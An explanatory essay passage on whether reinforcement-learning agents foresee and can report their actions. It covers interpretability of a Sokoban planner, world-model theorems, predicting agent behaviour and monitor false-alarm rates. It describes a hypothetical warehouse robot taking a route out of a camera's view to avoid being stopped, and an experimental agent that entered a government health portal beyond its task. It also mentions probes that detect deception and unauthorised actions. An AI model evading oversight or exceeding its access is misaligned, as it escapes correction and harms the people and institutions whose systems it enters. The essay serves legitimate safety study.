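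Continued learning would help only if something in the warehouse detects the damage and lowers the robot's reward for it. A simulator can do that easily, but a real warehouse may have no sensor for lost records. The robot would then crush the crate, deliver its parcel on the eighth move and receive its reward of 10 as before, so continued learning would preserve the habit.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post comparing two ways of describing purposeful behaviour, repeats the standard observation that an animal with goal-directed control can change its behaviour rapidly when its environment starts to respond differently to its actions. Similarly, a planning robot that sees the compactor crush one empty box can revise its prediction for that cell and choose a new route on its next run. But until it sees or is told about such a change, its model is as out of date as the Q-table.

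### Accounting for the harm afterward

To reconstruct an accident, the manager needs a record of where the robot was, what it did and what happened to the crate. This requires no prediction, so a model-free robot's log works as well as a planner's.

A planner's log could also include the states it expected to pass through. If these included an intact crate on an ordinary floor, the robot's model was wrong, and if they included a crushed crate, its objective was at fault. A model-free robot's log has no such record, though a belief map saved during training could provide some of the same information.

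A record is useful only once somebody examines it. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria (Anews, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026).

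The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says this happened between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Anews reports that the agent had difficulty with the task, examined technical information and source code, and then opened internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

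OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company had begun to review earlier training and evaluation runs because of a separate incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It told the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September.

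OpenAI's description of the breach also changed, even though the company had a record of the run. In the September email, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, the company's later statement included credentials among the things the model retrieved.

In this case, the agent's actions were discovered late because of when people examined the records. The discovery could have been just as late with an agent that had planned every command, so the delay doesn't show that this agent could not foresee its actions. Its persistence also doesn't show whether it planned ahead, since it may have read the source code as part of a plan or may have been reacting to one obstacle after another.

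An Australian government review of the breach produced 18 recommendations in November. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relies on the BBC, describes two that concern accountability. One would require companies to report AI safety incidents within set deadlines. The other would create an offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful activities and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. On that description, a court would examine the company's precautions without having to decide what the agent foresaw.

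### Does foresight make an agent safer?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. The compactor example gives this view some support. A robot with foresight can show the manager what a plan would lead to before starting it, and can avoid some accidents it has never had. The robot without foresight destroys the records even though its training gave it no reason to want them destroyed.

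Other writers see the danger in planning itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists properties of AI systems that could be dangerous, including advanced capability and "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a misaligned agent that makes foresighted, goal-directed plans. Christiano presents his approval-directed agent as an alternative to goal-directed behaviour, partly for safety.

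To see their concern, suppose the warehouse robot can predict both the manager and the compactor, and its designer still hasn't attached a penalty to crushed crates. The robot's model predicts that the manager will stop it if a camera shows it approaching the compactor, and a stopped run earns nothing. A route behind the shelves, out of the camera's view, would take two extra moves and deliver the parcel on the tenth. That route is worth about 3.9, more than the 3.1 for going round by the other aisle, so the planner takes it. The same ability to look ahead that lets it avoid accidents it has never had lets it avoid being stopped, even on its first attempt. A model-free robot could also learn to take the hidden route, but only after the manager had stopped it several times and it had found the route by chance.

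A defender of foresight can reply that the objective is at fault. With a penalty of 20 for a crushed crate, the same planner would leave the compactor alone from its first day. The manager could also read the plan in advance and ask why it sends the robot behind the shelves.

Both parts of this reply depend on people keeping up with the agent. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that a reward may leave out some of what people value, and that an agent better at maximising a flawed objective is more likely to push it far enough to cause bad results. A poor planner might never find the route behind the shelves. The essay also argues that more intelligent agents have better models of their environment, which anyone predicting their actions has to capture. If so, a plan becomes harder to check as the planner improves.

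The essay goes further and offers a proof that a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent one. A worse model would have to predict a better model accurately, which the essay treats as a contradiction. The proof fails because a model that is worse overall can still be right about a particular question. The manager may know much less than the robot about traffic in the aisles and still predict correctly that the robot will finish at the packing station. An observer could also run a copy of the agent in a simulator. It is more plausible that prediction merely tends to get harder as agents become more capable.

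How far ahead an agent plans also matters. Barak and Edelman distinguish systems with short-term goals from systems that plan their own long-term strategies. They compare the first to software developers or architects, whose products other people can judge, and the second to leaders of companies and countries, whose strategies take much longer to evaluate. The warehouse robot needs to look only three moves ahead to save the records. An agent could have that much foresight without the long-term planning that worries the critics, although even a short plan was enough to get round the camera.

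An agent without foresight can still have long-term aims. Q-values include distant rewards, so a model-free robot can learn a habit that is rewarded only much later. Limiting how far into the future rewards count is a separate choice from limiting the agent's ability to plan.

Designers may not fully control whether an agent has foresight, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they can settle the dispute by building agents without it. The essay on unpredictability grants that reinforcement learning doesn't require a model, but argues that an agent can't act well for long in a complex environment without one. If that is right, training that rewards success in such environments will favour agents that predict, whether or not designers intend it.

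## Do model-free agents learn to plan anyway?

The best evidence that a neural network can learn to look ahead through model-free training comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A push that looks helpful now can prevent the player from finishing the puzzle many moves later, so researchers often use Sokoban to study planning.

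In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) introduced DRC, a model-free agent that plays Sokoban well. Its network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. DRC updates this memory several times before each move, and each update is called a "tick". More ticks improved its play, and it rivalled agents with built-in planning. It also solved more levels when it had to stand still for the first few steps, which gave it extra ticks before its first real move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found the same benefit from extra computation in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*. According to Chung and colleagues, DRC outperforms MuZero, a well-known model-based agent, at Sokoban.

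An agent that uses a Q-table gains nothing from standing still, because the table's entries don't change while it waits. DRC's improvement therefore suggests that it uses the extra time to look ahead. But its behaviour alone can't show this, since the network might instead be applying complicated rules of thumb that work better after more ticks.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the memory of a trained DRC agent to find out whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

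Their agent played on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. It had three layers, each with its own memory, and made three ticks per move. Each memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The researchers guessed that a planner with this structure would store its plan square by square, and they looked for two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto this square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
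- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

Each concept labels every square up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after watching it play the whole level.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a network's activations encode a given piece of information. The simplest probe took the 32 numbers for one square and computed a weighted sum for each label. It had only 160 parameters, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 levels the agent had played and tested them on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself instead of the network's memory.

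Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right and would be useless. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes with the macro F1, which gives all five labels equal weight and is 1 for a perfect probe. Averaging their scores for the separate labels gives these results for the agent's final layer:

| Concept | What the probe sees | Score from the board | Score from the memory |
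| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach direction | Three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction | One square | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Box push direction | Three-by-three patch | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline predicts poorly because the contents of a single square reveal little about its future. The nine-square baseline does about twice as well, but still far worse than a probe given the network's memory for just one square. The network evidently computes much about where the agent and the boxes will go, and stores the prediction for each square in the matching part of its memory.

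This doesn't yet show that the agent plans. A network could encode such information without using it, or could have memorised what usually happens on boards of a certain shape.

### How the plans form and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive ticks, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at the same time. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because both ends of each route are known from the start, and the two halves can meet in the middle.

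The agent also seemed to abandon bad plans. In one level, its first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting to the other side. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the agent changed which box it would push to which target.

The researchers then changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another way round in all five examples they present. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the agent switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept to the old route in two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

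The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see, and they judged the drawings by eye. To measure the effect of extra time, they also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels. The probes' score rose over the 15 extra ticks, so the stored plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely.

Another test used levels with a trap. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but the target is at the mouth of a corridor, so the box would seal off another box and target at the far end. If the agent searches backward from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer, and it did. It needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. A rule of thumb such as "don't block corridors" wouldn't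 obviously take longer to apply to a long corridor than to a short one.

### Steering the agent through its plan

If the agent acts on the plan in its memory, changing the plan should change its behaviour. Bush and colleagues tested this in levels with a short route and a long one. The agent takes the short route when left alone, so they tried to make it take the long one by editing its memory.

The researchers used the probes to try to steer the agent onto the long route. A probe's weights for the label "never" are 32 numbers, and adding them to the network's memory for a square pushes it towards representing that square as one the agent will never enter. The researchers did this at every step for the squares along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. They used 200 levels in which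 the agent had to walk one of the routes and 200 in which it had to push a box along one. Each set was made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made edits of similar size using random numbers.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random numbers | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random numbers |
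| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely with the random numbers used. Part of the effect may therefore come from merely disturbing the network along the short route. But edits using the probe weights worked much better, especially in the third layer, and the stored plan changed along with the behaviour.

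Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. In 200 levels with the corridor trap, it failed every time unless it had extra computation time. The researchers edited its memory to represent a plan to step into the corridor, without touching its plan for the box. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Changing the agent's planned path had changed its conflicting plan for the box, which is hard to explain if the memory holds only a list of habits. This result is also better evidence that the network evaluates its plans than the drawings are.

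This ability appeared early in training. The researchers saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million. The copies that benefited from extra thinking time were the ones whose memory encoded the two concepts well.

Bush and colleagues found similar signs in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, a ResNet. They also report preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man game. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. DRC's memory is laid out like the board, and Sokoban severely penalises short-sighted moves, so this combination may be unusually favourable to learning to plan.

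### A plan without a timetable

The plan in DRC's memory gives a direction to move from each place rather than a list of actions, so it doesn't show when the agent will reach each place. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the network's entire memory to directly predict the agent's action in n steps, but these probes reportedly did little better than the baseline.

An agent can act on such a map even though the map doesn't record when each move will happen, because the agent needs only the arrow for its current square. To predict the agent's seventh move, someone has to start at that square, follow the arrows one at a time, and keep track of where the boxes have gone. If the route crosses itself, the shared square has only one arrow, for the next visit, and the network has to replace it once the agent has passed. The map of box pushes shows a route for each box but doesn't show which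 box the agent will push first. The successor representation loses the order of events in much the same way.

The stored plans also had more mistakes about the agent's own walking than about the boxes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then fills in the steps between pushes. If so, its memory would be more useful for predicting events, such as whether a box will reach a target, than for predicting the agent's actions. Measuring how well observers can forecast behaviour from inner states requires prediction experiments as well as a good probe score.

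### Foraging in a larger world

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a messier setting. Their model-free agents, which have a recurrent network with 512 units, live on a 96 by 96 grid but see only the nine by eleven squares around them. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and the map is new each time.

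After training, the agents first explored in widening loops and later went directly back to places where they had found food. They preferred patches where they had seen more cows, eaten less and met fewer predators. An agent with no memory did much worse. This behaviour requires the agent to remember places and weigh several of their features, but it doesn't require the agent to imagine going to them. A network could learn to assign a value to each remembered patch and head for the best one.

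The researchers also trained decoders on the network's memory to estimate where the agent had been and where it would be. The estimates were better than chance for up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues take as evidence of long-range planning. This evidence is weaker than that of Bush and colleagues because an agent's present position already reveals something about its future position. For example, an agent at the eastern edge can't go farther east. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also didn't edit the memory to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

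These agents were also trained to output their current position relative to where they started. When the researchers removed this objective, the decoders no longer beat chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Outputting a current position isn't the same as predicting the next state, so the agents still had no explicit world model. But the information about future positions didn't emerge from reward alone, whereas it did in Sokoban.

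### What a competent policy must encode

The evidence so far concerns particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a general result that doesn't require access to the network. Murphy's textbook summarizes it as showing that an agent that can achieve any multi-step goal must have learned a world model, but the implications for model-free agents depend on the result's exact terms.

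The agent in the theorem receives a goal as well as a state. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either immediately, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, such as "go to the shelf, then lift a box, then reach the packing station". The number of parts is the goal's depth, so this one has a depth of 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it achieves any of them.

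Richens and colleagues compare an agent with the best possible agent rather than expecting it to succeed every time. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to some depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, though possibly by a long route, and must always make the same choice when it has the same history and goal.

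The proof gives a procedure for extracting the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper successfully lifts a certain kind of box 70% of the time, and someone wants to find this number without watching the gripper. They can offer the robot an either-or goal:

- Drive north first, then try the lift ten times, and succeed at most r times.
- Drive south first, then try the lift ten times, and succeed more than r times.

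The robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. With r = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so a robot that always takes the better option drives south. With r = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it drives north. An observer who raises r one step at a time and sees only the robot's first move, never a lift, can infer from the switch at 7 that the lift works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More attempts would give a narrower range.

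A robot that makes mistakes gives a blurrier answer. When the two alternatives have almost the same chance of success, it can choose the worse one and still stay within its failure rate, so the switch may come slightly early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the extracted probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, and δ is its failure rate. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

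| Goal depth | Largest possible error | Range for the extracted probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The guarantee is nearly worthless at a depth of 5 and strong at 500, but an agent that can reliably carry out 500 steps in the right order is already very capable. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds at goals of depth 500 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still encode this probability to within 0.10.

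The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, the error bound at a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the accident's probability, so the agent could meet every assumption of the theorem and still behave as if the accident never happens. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn such improbable transitions.

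The theorem also gives no guarantee about harm that can't be undone, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The procedure depends on this, since the agent has to return and repeat the same action many times. If the warehouse robot crushes the only copy of a customer's records, it can't return to the earlier state and try again. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Sokoban either, because some moves in the game can't be undone.

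### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

For a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no useful bound. To check whether this was only a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues examined agents that pursue only goals they must achieve on the next step. They show that, in general, nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent, however well it performs. They prove this by constructing an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probability is.

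This is because an immediate choice requires only a ranking of actions. If the robot's goal is to be holding a box after its next move, it only needs to identify lifting as the action most likely to achieve this, whether lifting works 60% or 99% of the time. The exact probability starts to matter when the robot has to compare chains of events.

This result doesn't cover every simple agent. It excludes the Q-learning robot in the warehouse, which takes distant rewards into account instead of pursuing only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues' main theorem doesn't apply to the robot either, because it has a single task and can't be given a goal such as lifting a box at most six times out of ten.

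### Testing and extending the theorem

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities (most of them zero). They trained agents on different amounts of random experience. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's central assumption. The extracted probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the average error shrank with depth at the rate the formula predicts. This suggests that an agent doesn't have to be competent at everything for the procedure to work. But the environment had only 20 states, and a low average error could hide large errors in the few transitions that matter for safety.

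*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension lets the agent choose at random, whereas the 2025 theorem allowed chance only in the environment. The observer now has to know how likely the agent is to make each first move, and the failure rate has to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet an observer learns nothing about the true probability from its choices.

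The guarantee is also weaker. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 501.

The second extension covers agents that see only part of the state, as a real warehouse robot would. It seems to imply that even a blind agent must know its surroundings, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The reason is that the goals refer to the true state and set no time limit. A blind agent can wander at random until it has tried the action often enough, and it needs the probability only to choose its first move. It may achieve the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if speed mattered, and does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

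Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. An observer can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of asking about every way to get at most six successes in ten attempts. If an ideal agent prefers seven successes in a row to a single failure, but prefers the single failure to eight successes in a row, the action must succeed about 80% or 81% of the time. This makes the theorem's competence requirement more realistic, though the agent still has to handle long sequences.

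### Information that is encoded but not reportable

These results change part of the argument that a policy lacks the environment's transition probabilities. If an agent is competent at many deep goals, its policy contains them. With enough effort, someone could extract these probabilities from the agent's choices and combine them with the policy for its current goal to calculate what it will probably do next.

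DRC, the Sokoban agent, is a counterexample to Ashton and Franklin's claim that a model-free agent cannot predict the effects of its actions. Model-free training gave it a memory that encodes where the boxes will go, and it acts on that information. It also runs several rounds of search while choosing an action, which Ashton and Franklin's description of an agent that "looks up" its next action leaves out.

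Whether this counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term has no settled meaning and that some people would say even a policy contains one. Bush and colleagues call DRC's memory an implicit model. It serves some of the same purposes as an explicit world model but works differently.

Ashton and Franklin's claim that the agent can't tell anyone what it will do is much harder to dispute. DRC's memory contains a plan, but the agent can communicate only by moving. To read the plan, Bush and colleagues had to choose the concepts, label thousands of levels after the agent had played them, and train probes, which the agent can't use itself.

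The world model in Richens and colleagues' theorem is even less accessible to the agent. It is spread over the agent's responses to a long series of hypothetical goals, and the agent normally faces one goal at a time. To report a single probability, it would have to ask itself the either-or questions, record its answers and do the calculation. Nothing in its training gives it a reason to do so. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains.

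Similarly, people can't always put into words what guides their behaviour. A cyclist's movements depend on how the bicycle will respond, but most cyclists can't say which way they first turn the handlebars to go left. A physicist could work it out by watching them ride.

The gap also explains why the Sokoban results don't contradict Yau and colleagues' theorem that a Q-value can fail to reveal which future it depends on. The probes read the network's memory, which holds much more information than the values or action probabilities it outputs. A manager with such probes for the warehouse robot could inspect its plan before it moved, even though the robot couldn't describe the plan.

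An engineer could also add an output that reports what the memory contains. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agents had an output for their current position, and it drew on the same memory as their choice of action. The Sokoban agent could have one for the routes of its boxes. Somebody would have to train it to report correctly and check that it still did so in unfamiliar levels. Language models can already answer in words, but that alone doesn't connect their answers to whatever determines their actions.

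## How well can an outside observer predict what the agent will do?

To predict an agent's next five moves, an observer needs to know which states the agent will pass through. If the agent plans, the observer may be able to find this information in the agent's own computations. Otherwise, the observer can run a copy of the agent in a simulator and watch where it goes. Chung and colleagues tried both methods on four agents that had learned to play Sokoban. In their slides, they compare the first method to recording an animal's brain activity and the second to watching the animal in an artificial world.

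### Four Sokoban agents

MuZero and Thinker use a world model to imagine possible sequences of moves, called rollouts, before they act. DRC is model-free, but Bush and colleagues later found a plan in its memory. IMPALA is also model-free, and Chung and colleagues class it as non-planning because it shows no planning-like behaviour.

The researchers kept each agent's policy fixed, recorded its play, and trained a separate neural network to predict what it would do next. This predictor always saw the current board and the agent's current action. In the inner state approach, it also saw some of the computation behind that action:

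| Agent | Type | What the predictor saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | Plans with a world model | The rollout it visited most often |
| Thinker | Plans with a world model | All its rollouts |
| DRC | Model-free, seems to plan | Its recurrent memory |
| IMPALA | Model-free, doesn't seem to plan | The last convolutional layer of its network |

The predictor had to name the agent's next five actions, and its answer counted as correct only if all five were right. It also had to predict whether the agent would step on a blue tile within five steps. Chung and colleagues measured the blue-tile predictions with the F1 score, which is high only if the predictor identifies most of these events and most of the events it predicts happen.

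### Plans and simulations

Access to MuZero's plan raised the predictor's accuracy on actions from 40% to 87%. A prediction counts as correct only if every move in it is right, so even 40% takes some skill. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every move, the predictor would get each move right about 83% of the time without the plan and about 97% with it.

Inner states helped less with the model-free agents. Chung and colleagues describe the improvement for DRC and IMPALA as moderate in their paper, but call IMPALA's "minimal" in their slides. For the blue tile, the plans of MuZero and Thinker again helped a lot, but the inner states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all. Chung and colleagues think those two agents probably ignore the tile, so their networks don't need to encode it.

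DRC's memory contains a plan, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineered much of the mechanism behind it. But the plan doesn't include the timing of each move, so it doesn't directly show whether the agent will reach the blue tile within five steps. MuZero's plan is easier to use because it is a list of moves, which a predictor can almost copy out. An observer who reads DRC's plan early may also see a move that the agent will never make, because the plan can change. Bush and colleagues report that mistakes in the planned route are usually minor and that the agent almost always fixes them later.

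For the simulation-based approach, the researchers trained a world model of Sokoban, ran a copy of the agent in it from the current board, and gave the resulting rollouts to the predictor. With a perfect world model and enough rollouts, the share in which the agent steps on the blue tile would approach the true probability that it does so.

Chung and colleagues used simulation to predict the actions of two model-free agents, DRC and IMPALA, and it worked very well. An observer with a good simulator could predict these agents better than an observer using the inner state approach, with access to the agents' plans, could predict the planners MuZero and Thinker. Neither model-free agent can report its next five moves, but an observer could still predict them.

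Sokoban suits this method because a push always has the same effect in the same position, so a network can learn the rules almost exactly. Reaching the blue tile is also a fairly common event. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in the next minute, a batch of 100 perfect simulations has only about a 10% chance of containing an accident. To estimate that risk, an observer has to run thousands of simulations before the minute is up.

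### When the world model is poor

Before the experiments, Chung and colleagues conjectured that inner states would predict better than simulation unless the simulator was very close to the real environment. They tested this by making prediction harder in three separate ways: using a smaller world model, making the environment partly random, and hiding part of the environment's state.

Plans generally predicted actions better than simulations did. A planner that has trained with an imperfect model has learned to act with it, so its plans already reflect the model's errors. Suppose a planning warehouse robot wrongly believes that the east aisle is clear. It plans to drive east and does, so its plan correctly predicts its next move despite the error. A model-free robot has never had to cope with a faulty model. If a simulation of it contains a shelf that doesn't exist, the simulated robot will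 swerve while the real one drives straight on.

The results for events were more mixed. Whether the robot gets through the east aisle depends on what is there, and a plan made with a faulty model can correctly predict the robot's next action but be wrong about where it will end up. The planner's model may also not represent the event at all.

Chung and colleagues read plans from MuZero and Thinker but ran simulations of DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference in robustness may come from the agents rather than the methods. The evidence also covers only one puzzle, four algorithms, five-step forecasts and fixed policies.

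### Longer forecasts and language-model agents

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri and Russo, 2025) presents a way to forecast individual steps without simulation. The method learns a separate prediction for each future step, up to a chosen limit, and builds each one on a shorter-range prediction. For example, to find the chance that the warehouse robot will be in the north aisle in exactly three moves, it averages the chance of being there exactly two moves later over the states the robot might reach next. The method can also learn what would follow from an action the agent would not normally take, so a user can compare the outcomes with those of its usual action.

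This restores the timing that a successor representation loses, but it doesn't show which events happen on the same run. If the robot has a 50% chance of being in the aisle at the second move and a 50% chance at the third, the probability that it enters at all could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 concerns language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or sending an email. Researchers have applied both of Chung and colleagues' methods to these agents. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that an agent's hidden states reliably predict whether the outcome will be honest or deceptive before the step at which the agent commits to it. The signal gets easier to read as the run goes on, so earlier predictions are less certain. *The Agent Knew* (2026) applies the same idea to actions that exceed an agent's authorization.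 It argues for examining activations because the agent doesn't write them, whereas a human approver sees only the agent's request and a monitor reads only what the agent writes.

The evidence on world models is less encouraging. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict whether an agent's actions would break a safety rule. The models assessed the current action and up to five later ones in recorded runs of office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. Several models caught far fewer risky cases beyond the current action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady.

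Accuracy can hide this because most actions are safe, just as most Sokoban squares are labeled "never". Zhao and colleagues found that some less accurate models detected risks several steps ahead more reliably than more accurate ones.

### Behaviour in new conditions

All these predictors learn from an agent's past behaviour and are tested under much the same conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from past behaviour once conditions change. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model and picks the action with the best expected result under that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each action does in the environment where it was observed. The observer sees the agent's choices and their results but not its internal workings.

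Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The company that runs it wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure into a certain range. During training, 40 of every 100 patients were already in that range. Treatment A worked for all 40, and treatment B worked for 20 of them.

It may seem obvious that the AI will choose A for the new patients. But the second drug also changes the blood pressure of the other 60, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment with their blood pressure in the new range. They may not respond like the first 40, because whatever made their blood pressure different could also affect how well the treatments work. All the observer can say is how many successes the AI might expect:

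| Treatment | Successes among the 40 | Possible successes among the other 60 | Expected success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 0 to 60 | 40% to 100% |
| B | 20 | 0 to 60 | 20% to 80% |

The AI might therefore believe that A is better by as much as 80 percentage points, or that it is worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues show that the uncertainty is real by giving two world models that fit the training data exactly. In the first, A would work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the second, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose A and an AI with the second would choose B, but an observer who saw them only in the original environment could not tell them apart, however long they watched.

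More relevant experience narrows the possibilities. If the success rates in the example stay the same but 90 of every 100 training patients have blood pressure in the new range, A must work for at least 90% of the new patients, and B can work for at most 55% (45 successes plus all 10 unknown cases). The observer could then rule out B. With these success rates, the observer can do so whenever more than two thirds of the training patients are in the new range.

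Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds are exact for this kind of change, where the observer knows which variable will be fixed and at what value. Watching the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds. If the agent knows only that something about certain variables will change, and the observer doesn't know how either, the observer can't rule out any action, however much past behaviour it has seen.

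The bounds also get looser under more realistic assumptions. In one of Bellot and colleagues' calculations, the worst case for A falls from 40 points behind B to 55 points behind if the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that only resembles the measured outcome. Some limits on its behaviour remain if the two are closely related, but none remain if the observer knows nothing about how they are related.

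A model-free agent with a fixed policy is easier to predict in one respect, because it doesn't replan when conditions change. Suppose the medical AI is a lookup table, and its state includes the patient's blood pressure but not the second drug. It will give the new patients treatment A, as it did earlier patients with the same blood pressure. The observer can be sure of this choice without knowing whether the treatment will work for 40% of the patients or all of them.

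### Rare harms and false alarms

As with the alarms about the compactor, most of a good predictor's alarms can be false when the harm is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 episodes are harmful, and that a predictor catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful episodes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless episodes | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

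Only 9 of about 109 alarms are real, or roughly 8%. In general, if a fraction b of episodes is harmful, and the predictor catches a fraction c of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

share of alarms that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Catching every harmful episode would raise the share only to 9%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The 1% false alarm rate also has to hold for a whole episode. If a monitor checked the agent at each of 50 steps, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of harmless episodes.

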